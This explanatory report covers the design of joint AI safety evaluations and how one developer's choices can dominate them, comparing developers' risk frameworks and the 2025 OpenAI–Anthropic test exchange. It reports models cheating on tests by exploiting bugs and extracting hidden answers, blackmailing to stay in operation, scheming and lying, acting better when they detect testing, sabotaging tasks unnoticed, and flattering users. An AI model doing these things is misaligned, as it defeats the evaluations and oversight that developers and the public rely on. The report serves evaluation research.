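# Designing joint safety evaluations between AI developers with different risk priorities

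## What a joint model evaluation is and how one side can come to control it

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and habits before release, and often again afterwards. A joint evaluation is a safety test of one or more AI models that two or more organizations, such as rival companies, government institutes or independent testing groups, plan, run or report together. Each organization has its own risk taxonomy (a list of the kinds of harm it tracks and the thresholds at which it acts) and its own threat priorities (how much weight it gives each kind of harm when it spends effort or draws conclusions). One company may worry most about a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, while another worries most about a model that deceives the people supervising it. If the two test a model together, whoever picks the tests can strongly influence the result.

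### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation concerned loss of human control, in particular through a model able to automate AI research. Nobody can stage that harm in a laboratory, so METR used a suite of software tasks as a stand-in. It reported the result as a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Choosing tasks to represent the harm takes judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators write down in advance the concept they intend to measure and why their tasks capture it.

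The test set-up consists of the prompts, tools, limits and software through which a model runs. METR used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model picks an action, sees what happened and picks again. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the full ability, or the typical behaviour, of the model under test. OpenAI helped METR with this by providing access to the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to configuring Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and a "railfree" version of the model (presumably one without its guardrails). An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same items that go into the final score will tend to report too high a number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests using two to five items for exploration and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end.

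A single run is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently even with its randomness setting at zero. Evaluators therefore repeat each item and decide how to combine the results. If a model succeeds in one try out of ten, its mean score is 10%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone defending a network against a hacker who can retry without penalty should care about the second number. Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set it against a simulated company network.

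The grader is the person, rule or AI model that scores a model's output, and the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on the grading rule. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). When cheating counted as success, it exceeded 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

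The last parts of the evaluation are a threshold and a written conclusion. The threshold was the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, and METR concluded that the model did not reach it. The time horizon could not support that conclusion, so METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions because of their review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

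### What a model can do and what it tends to do

That evaluation mostly tested capability, or whether a model can do something. A propensity test measures whether the model tends to do it. Models with similar capability can differ in propensity. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study that put models in simulated criminal scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual turns about equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do excessive harm. Questioning the models afterwards would not have revealed this difference, since both refused at high rates.

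The two kinds of test also call for different conditions. A capability test should draw out the model's best performance, so the tests in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ran with the models' cyber safeguards off. A propensity test needs conditions closer to ordinary use, because an evaluator who pushes the model hard enough may produce the behaviour they are testing for. Each can also affect the measurement of the other. For example, cheating is a propensity, but it moved a capability estimate from 11 hours to 270.

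Propensities are also scored differently from capabilities. In the standard models, more capability never lowers a score, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) places each propensity on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a band on that scale. A model whose propensity falls inside the band should succeed on the item, and a model outside it should fail. Two developers could therefore agree about how cautious a model is and still disagree about how cautious it ought to be. The band is hard to determine even with the same written rubric. When an AI rater was asked to recover the bands that the item generator had stored, it matched both ends on 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

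There are fewer shared methods for testing propensities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts propensity tests outside the scope of its guide, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) leaves them for later work. A developer worried mainly about deception therefore has fewer shared methods to cite than one worried mainly about hacking.

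### Three ways to run one together

In reciprocal testing, each developer runs its own tests on the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, each using its internal evaluations on the other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that they later came close to a further deal. Each developer has full control of the tests it runs but almost no control over the tests of its own models, beyond deciding what access to give. The result is two verdicts, which may cover different dangers.

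Under a shared protocol, the partners agree on one set of tests and rules and sign one result. Government institutes have come closest to this. For example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the exercise. Each side formally has a veto over every step, but a good deal probably depends on who writes the first draft and whose software is already working when the deadline comes.

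A third party can also run the tests for both developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, work for which METR accepts no payment. Neither developer then chooses the tests, but both keep some control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up any right to approve the public report. They could still redact their non-public information, and any of them could have left silently before approving its use. METR also writes that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly to preserve its working relationships with them. A developer can also limit an evaluation in advance by restricting access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research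 group Nightingale, complained that the outside assessors whom OpenAI had just admitted have "very narrow scopes". A third party also has its own threat priorities, so one that specializes in loss of control will not do much for a developer that fears pathogens.

### Dominance, and where it gets in

One developer dominates a joint evaluation if the evaluation uses only that developer's choices and the other developer's choices would have led to a different conclusion. Let *a* be the choices that developer A would make, *b* those that B would make, and *C* the conclusion that follows from a set of choices. A dominated the evaluation if it ran on *a* alone and *C(a)* ≠ *C(b)*. The same test works for a single choice, with everything else held fixed.

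A can dominate without acting in bad faith, for example by being better prepared. A one-sided choice is not dominance if *C(a)* = *C(b)*, because it then did not matter who chose. Running both sets of choices and reporting both results is not dominance either, even if the results conflict.

Alder and Birch, two hypothetical developers, agree to test Birch's new model together. Alder worries most about models that help people make biological weapons, while Birch worries most about models that deceive their operators.

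Suppose one developer, Alder, has a finished set of biology tests, while the other, Birch, has only half built its deception scenarios. They run what is ready, the model passes, and they clear it in the joint report without a single test for deception. The biology results may not show how the model would do on deception. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares how four safety benchmarks rank twelve models. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.10, no better than chance. Some runs were missing and the comparison covers only four benchmarks, but it gives no reason to think that one safety test can substitute for another. Similarly, when *DeepSight* (2026) scored fourteen models on nine kinds of risk, none came first on more than two.

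Suppose Birch gets its deception tests included, but only as 20 items beside Alder's 400. If the report gives one pooled pass rate, the model can fail every deception item and still score 95%. The mix of harmless and harmful requests within one kind of harm also affects the score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test favors permissive models if most of its requests are harmless and cautious models if most are harmful.

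Whoever chooses the test set-up, including the model's token budget, can strongly affect the score. When Alder runs Birch's model in Alder's own agent software, the model struggles with the unfamiliar tools and gets a reassuringly low score. The budget can also have a large effect. OpenAI cites an AISI hacking test in which raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

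The choice of judge is easier to overlook. Suppose Alder and Birch define deception to include misleading omissions, but Alder's model, acting as judge, passes everything short of an outright lie. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges and found them broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they already applied. So agreeing on a definition may make little difference if one side supplies the judge. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters, but less. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), twelve versions of a judge's instructions produced broadly similar rankings of six models (average rank correlation 0.89). The safest and least safe models kept their places, but those in the middle swapped. Wording could therefore change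 the order of rival developers' models, which may well be close in safety.

The choice of threshold can decide the result even when everyone accepts the measurements. Suppose Birch's model deceives its operator in 3% of runs. Birch would raise the alarm at 1% and Alder at 5%, and the report uses Alder's threshold, so it raises no alarm. Real thresholds are often written in words rather than numbers, which leaves more room for interpretation. For OpenAI, a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and evaluators could disagree about how many systems count as "many". The result can also depend on the burden of proof. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its then unreleased Astra model, but a partner that requires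 positive proof could read the same data as a pass.

A summary score needs weights. Suppose Alder's analyst weights every kind of harm equally and calls this neutral, although Birch would have counted deception double. Equal weighting is still a choice, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes it as an artifact of benchmark design. In the usage data cited there, sexual content appears more than a hundred times as often as self-harm. But weighting by frequency would give very little weight to rare catastrophes, the harms Alder and Birch both care about.

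Finally, whoever writes the report chooses how to describe the results. Alder may write "no evidence of serious deception" where Birch would have written "too few tests to tell", and both descriptions fit the data. Control over publication is a more direct way to shape what readers learn. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. By contrast, SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, gives developers no authority to redact unfavourable findings.

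Checking these points one at a time can miss dominance. Suppose Alder's lenient grader finds deception in 2% of runs and Birch's strict one finds it in 8%, while Alder's threshold is 10% and Birch's is 5%. The model passes with Alder's grader and threshold. It still passes with Birch's grader and Alder's threshold (8% is under 10%), or with Alder's grader and Birch's threshold (2% is under 5%). It fails only when both are Birch's, because 8% is over 5%.

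Both developers can lose when one controls the evaluation. Either can score badly on a harm that it ranks low and has spent little on preventing. Either can also get a clean report because nobody tested for the harm it fears most, and may then release a model based on that report. Even the developer in control gets a result that its rival can dismiss.

Scientists in other fields have had this problem for longer. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on their predictions before they see the data. In a many-laboratory replication, research groups run the same protocol to see whether a published effect recurs. Both require people with a stake in the answer to agree on what counts as a fair test, and there are records of how past attempts went.

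## How developers' published lists of serious risks differ

Alder and Birch are invented, but real developers publish their lists of serious risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which also describe what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, among them Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overlap a good deal, but a test result that requires one of these companies to act can have no formal meaning under another's framework.

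### What each company has committed itself to

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that crosses "High" generally needs safeguards before release. A model that crosses "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified the required safeguards. OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories", such as a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, but sets no thresholds for them.

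OpenAI is replacing this version of its framework, which it said on August 18, 2026 no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still judged its next model by the 2025 wording, using the same two conditions for Critical cyber capability in *Path to Astra*. On September 3, OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level, with stronger protections against misuse and misalignment (OpenAI, 2026, *Safety overview*).

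Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Four of its thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plan separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do, but it won't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

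That is a looser promise than Anthropic used to make. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy, so the old promise was less firm than it looked. OpenAI's commitments are also "binding" only in the sense that the company has imposed them on itself and can release itself from them. Its leadership can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.

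Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17, 2026. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, according to a post the company has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the addition but argues that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

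| Harm | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked. High: meaningful help for a novice making a known threat. Critical: an expert can develop a dangerous new one, or the model completes the whole production cycle without people | Two thresholds: significant help for people with basic technical training; standing in for scarce top experts in developing novel weapons | Critical level |
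| Cyber attack | Tracked. High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a bare goal | Not among the four thresholds | Critical level |
| Automation of AI research | Tracked. High: like a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed | Threshold: can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed | One domain together with misalignment |
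| Loss of control or misalignment | Research categories, without thresholds | Threshold: enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | One domain together with AI research |
| Manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Not among the four thresholds, but bears on misalignment | Critical level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category since April 2025 | Not among the four thresholds | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
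| What follows from crossing | High: usually safeguards before release. Critical: also during development, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The company's own plan; stricter measures are recommendations to the industry | Mitigation |

Two companies can track the same harm under different names or with different thresholds, or one may not track it at all. Each case causes a different problem in a joint evaluation.

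### The same harm under different names

Suppose a model that helps train its successor hides a flaw in the training code. For Anthropic, this is a clear case of misaligned AI in a high-stakes setting. OpenAI, which has no category with that name, would probably file it under "Undermining Safeguards", which covers deception, sabotage and collusion with the systems meant to oversee the model. If the model also deliberately underperformed when OpenAI tested it for this ability, that would be "Sandbagging", a separate category. Google DeepMind would put the whole incident in a domain that also covers the speed of AI research.

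To translate between their frameworks, the partners can go through the scenarios one by one before testing and write down where each one belongs in both. Matching the category names would be quicker but less reliable, because the categories only partly overlap. For instance, Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on the AI system and what sensitive assets it can reach. Both depend on how a company uses the model, so testing the model alone cannot establish them.

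A risk can also affect a developer's safeguards when the developer lists it only as a research category. OpenAI sets no thresholds for its research categories, but its listed responses include a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. GPT-6 Astra qualifies because of its hacking ability. A developer worried about deception could therefore point out to OpenAI that evidence of deception already bears on OpenAI's own safeguards.

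### The same harm with a different threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about amateurs making known biological weapons, but their thresholds differ. OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a model gives a novice meaningful help to "create" a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's concerns significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. If biology graduates in a trial produced a known pathogen with a model's help but could not work out how to release it, OpenAI could reasonably rate the model High, while Anthropic could conclude that it had not crossed Anthropic's threshold.

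The thresholds for AI research are easier to compare because they contain numbers. Anthropic's is met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, three times as efficiently, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9² = 81. More generally, progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a scaleup of 9^*r* in a year.

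One of OpenAI's two routes to Critical is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. On Anthropic's scale that would be 9⁵, or about 59,000. Progress at three times the normal rate would give 9³ = 729, which is well past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's. (This assumes that the two companies mean the same thing by normal. OpenAI's baseline is 2024. Anthropic's is both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.)

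Crossing the threshold would also have different consequences for the two developers. OpenAI would have to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans, among other things, to log all critical AI development inside the company, run ambitious security projects and submit its risk reports to outside review. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from a positive result and more reason to contest it.

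The companies may be assessing different things. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic stated that it had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But a joint test of Mythos 5.2 could hardly have confirmed or refuted the filing, which was about the company's future.

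Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the doubling as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers noticed that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains in its changelog that version 3.1 rules out the second reading. Under the earlier wording, a rival developer acting in good faith could easily have measured the wrong thing in a joint evaluation.

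The two companies have also handled doubt about thresholds differently. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage despite this determination.

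When the partners' thresholds differ, they should report the measurement itself, on a scale that covers both thresholds, and let each company apply its own. This works well enough for thresholds defined as a rate of progress, but less well for those written in words, such as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

Thresholds may also become less important. Anthropic now wants developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, because it cannot specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a similar ambition for training runs. A joint result would then be one piece of evidence in a longer argument, and each company would have more freedom to decide how much weight to give it.

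### A harm that only one company tracks

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to no longer treat mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had adopted five criteria for tracked categories. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The company kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations, but outside the framework.

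Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its list of serious risks. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that this category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that the new tests include studies with human participants.

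In a hypothetical study of that kind, run jointly by all three companies, a thousand patients discuss a recommended treatment with a model. The researchers have instructed the model to talk half of them out of it. In that half, 40% refuse the treatment, compared with 15% in the other half.

If Google DeepMind has identified medical decisions as a high-stakes context, a difference of 25 percentage points is strong evidence that the model has reached a critical level and that the company must mitigate the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for the result to cross, so the result is background information for OpenAI. It is also background information under Anthropic's four thresholds, because the model was following instructions. But Anthropic's case for a model's safety is likely to include evidence that the model has no propensity to manipulate users. If the model had started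 dissuading patients without being told to, Anthropic would therefore have reason to treat the study as evidence of misalignment, even if the refusal rates were identical.

The positions are partly reversed for cyber attack. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical because of its hacking ability, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds is about hacking. Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social impact, so the omission doesn't mean it is indifferent to hacking.

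A company may also leave a harm off its tracked list because the harm is hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked to its research categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also split its old model autonomy category. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, but a model's abilities to act alone for long periods and to copy itself and survive became research categories because OpenAI considered its account of those threats too immature. The tracked list therefore partly reflects what OpenAI knows how to test. Two developers who build a joint evaluation from their tracked lists alone will tend to leave out the harms that are hardest to measure.

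Neither translation nor a common scale helps when only one partner tracks a harm, because the other has no threshold to apply. The partner that tracks it has to supply the test and the threshold, and the other has to agree in advance that the result will appear in the report. If they test only the harms both already track, the company with the shorter list gets the narrower evaluation it wants without having to argue for it.

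An agreement should also name the version of each framework. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, including version 3.3, which changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### How far shared lists help

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, gives them a common list of four systemic risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet this code and a California law, covers all four. OpenAI also has its own list, which omits manipulation and sets a much higher bar for severity. The framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

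The common list aligns the names of risks well, but the thresholds much less. For cyber attack and for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's upper two legal tiers reuse the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. OpenAI has written three tiers for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It has no tiers for manipulation, where it regards its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. So OpenAI would now have a name for what happened in the imaginary study of patients, but still no threshold for it.

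Anthropic likewise puts legal requirements that go beyond its policy into separate documents. A partner that asks either company for its list of risks should therefore ask which list it is getting.

Industry bodies have a weaker influence. OpenAI says it decides what to track using feedback from sources including academics, governments and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. That may encourage a common vocabulary, but OpenAI still sets its own thresholds. Developers also borrow directly from each other. For example, OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria. More formal agreement may be coming, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Anthropic would eventually like third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems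 and whether the arguments are good enough, partly because companies can have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### What the documents cannot show

A company's framework shows which risks it has promised to look for, but is poor evidence of how hard it looks. OpenAI had tracked cyber risk for years when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Afterwards the company made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. That extra computing is probably better evidence of OpenAI's priorities in August 2026 than the wording of its thresholds.

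Outsiders cannot easily judge how developers staff their safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not show which account is correct.

Companies sometimes disclose something about their effort. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a misalignment section of more than 60 pages, so the company clearly put a lot of work into that argument. But page counts are a crude measure, since a harm that is simple to test may need fewer pages. A developer could learn more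 about its partner's real priorities by asking how many people and how much computing were assigned to each harm before the last release.

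## The 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exchange and the 2026 talks on a contract

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic appears to be the only published case of reciprocal testing between AI developers. The two companies ran the tests in June and early July and released their reports on August 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. The models are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But both companies were fairly open about how they built the tests, so readers can see where one side's choices could have affected the outcome.

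### How the exchange worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For comparison, each company also reported results for its own models. All six models were already commercially available. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Claude models could work with or without such steps.

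OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API (the interface that outside software uses to send prompts to a model) and usually left reasoning on. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI made only minimal adjustments to its in-house tests. It cautioned readers against expecting an exact comparison because access differed and it knew its own models much better. It wanted to learn what kinds of misconduct the models might attempt in deliberately difficult situations, not to estimate how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

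Anthropic relied more on automation. An unofficial summary of its report on both companies' models describes three methods. Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models in unusual settings. Researchers hand-built fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care. An AI investigator ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long.

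OpenAI calls the exercise a "joint evaluation". Anthropic describes it on its *Alignment Science Blog* as "simultaneous alignment assessments", which is more accurate because the two sets of tests had few subjects in common.

| Tester | Category | What the tester looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Instruction hierarchy | Whether the model puts its operator's instructions above a user's | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 at keeping a password secret. The Claude models slightly beat o3 when instructions conflicted |
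| OpenAI | Jailbreaking | Whether disguised or manipulative requests get past the model's training | o3 and o4-mini led on the main automatic score, but most of the lead came from grading errors |
| OpenAI | Hallucination | Whether the model invents facts when it cannot look them up | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming | Whether the model breaks rules under pressure and lies about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. There was almost no difference between the companies |
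| Anthropic | Misuse | Whether the model helps with harmful requests | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | Whether the model flatters users or endorses their delusions | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions most often |
| Anthropic | Whistleblowing | Whether the model reports an organization's crimes on its own initiative | All did so occasionally, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest |
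| Anthropic | Self-preservation | Whether the model resorts to blackmail to stay in operation | All did when they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |
| Anthropic | Undermining oversight | Whether the model can sabotage a task without being noticed | The Claude models succeeded most often, mainly because they were more capable in general |

Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects. It was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with all of them except o3.

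### A grader that misread tactful refusals

OpenAI's larger jailbreak test used 60 questions on subjects that its own policies prohibit, each in about 20 disguised or manipulative versions. An automatic grader scored how harmful each answer was. The main measure was each model's average safety on the most harmful 10% of attempts. The two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the answers marked as failures and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader tended to misjudge answers that declined a request tactfully or redirected it. It did this with every model, but more often with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. In one example, a landlord who wants to keep out certain groups of tenants asks what other reason to give them. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants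 and explained what fair housing law requires, and the grader marked this as a failure.

The choice of measure probably magnified these errors. Sixty questions in 20 versions make 1,200 attempts, so the score depends on the worst 120. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0, a harmless one scores 1, and a model gives 24 harmful answers. If the grader also marks 36 harmless answers as harmful, the average over all 1,200 attempts falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. The average over the worst 120 falls from 0.80 to 0.50, because all 36 misgraded answers are among them.

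The grading errors favoured OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI disclosed this at length and gave examples, but its summary of findings was less favourable to Claude than the evidence. The summary's discussion of jailbreaks opens with the statement that the Claude models "performed less well" than o3 and o4-mini, and mentions the grading errors two sentences later. In OpenAI's other jailbreak test, where users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away the answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning was one of the two best performers.

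OpenAI was also free to decide, after seeing the scores, whether to check them by hand. It did, and the check helped Anthropic, its rival. A less scrupulous tester could have skipped the check, and Anthropic would have had no agreed right to a second review.

### Tests built around OpenAI's own weaknesses

For the scheming tests, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates models for deception, to build 13 environments in which an AI agent faces conflicting goals. In one, the agent can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better outcome. OpenAI ran each environment 100 times per model, recorded how often the model schemed, and averaged the 13 rates.

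An average like this can hide differences between environments. A model that schemes every time in one environment and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, and so does a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs in every environment. OpenAI therefore also counted the environments in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%. Even a rate of zero is not conclusive, because a model that schemes in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of not scheming in any of 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

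Almost all of the scenarios were developed adversarially against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, in particular o3-mini. This design probably favoured Claude, because scenarios developed against one model family will mostly expose that family's weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed the design and warned that it makes comparison between companies difficult.

OpenAI nevertheless found almost no difference between the two companies' models. The models may have been about equally prone to scheme, or the Claude models may have been more prone to it but had an easier test. Nobody built a similar set of scenarios against Claude and ran all the models on both sets, so there is no way to tell whether OpenAI's choice of scenarios changed the conclusion.

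The scheming rates have two other weaknesses as evidence. Both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes detected that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study of similar simulations, found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested, so a model that is better at spotting tests could look more honest than it is. The rates also don't measure how easy the scheming is to catch. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this explicitly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without such language. If the two models had equal rates, a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning would consider o3 safer.

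Two more of OpenAI's tests had a similar bias. Human testers had found the conversations with conflicting instructions by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the Claude models. It called Claude's good results "expected" for this reason. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, selected questions that were difficult for ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests were often harder on its own models because developers build tests to find faults in the models they are working on.

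### Equal conditions that were not equal

A company that deploys one of OpenAI's models can instruct it through a system message and a separate developer message. Claude had no equivalent of the developer message, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the comparison to give both companies' models the same inputs.

Omitting the developer message favoured Claude. In the math tutor test, adding it lifted o3 above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI published these figures alongside the main results. The omission was reasonable for comparing models, but less reasonable for comparing products as customers use them, since a customer worried about manipulation would use the developer message. The partners would have had to decide in advance which comparison they wanted.

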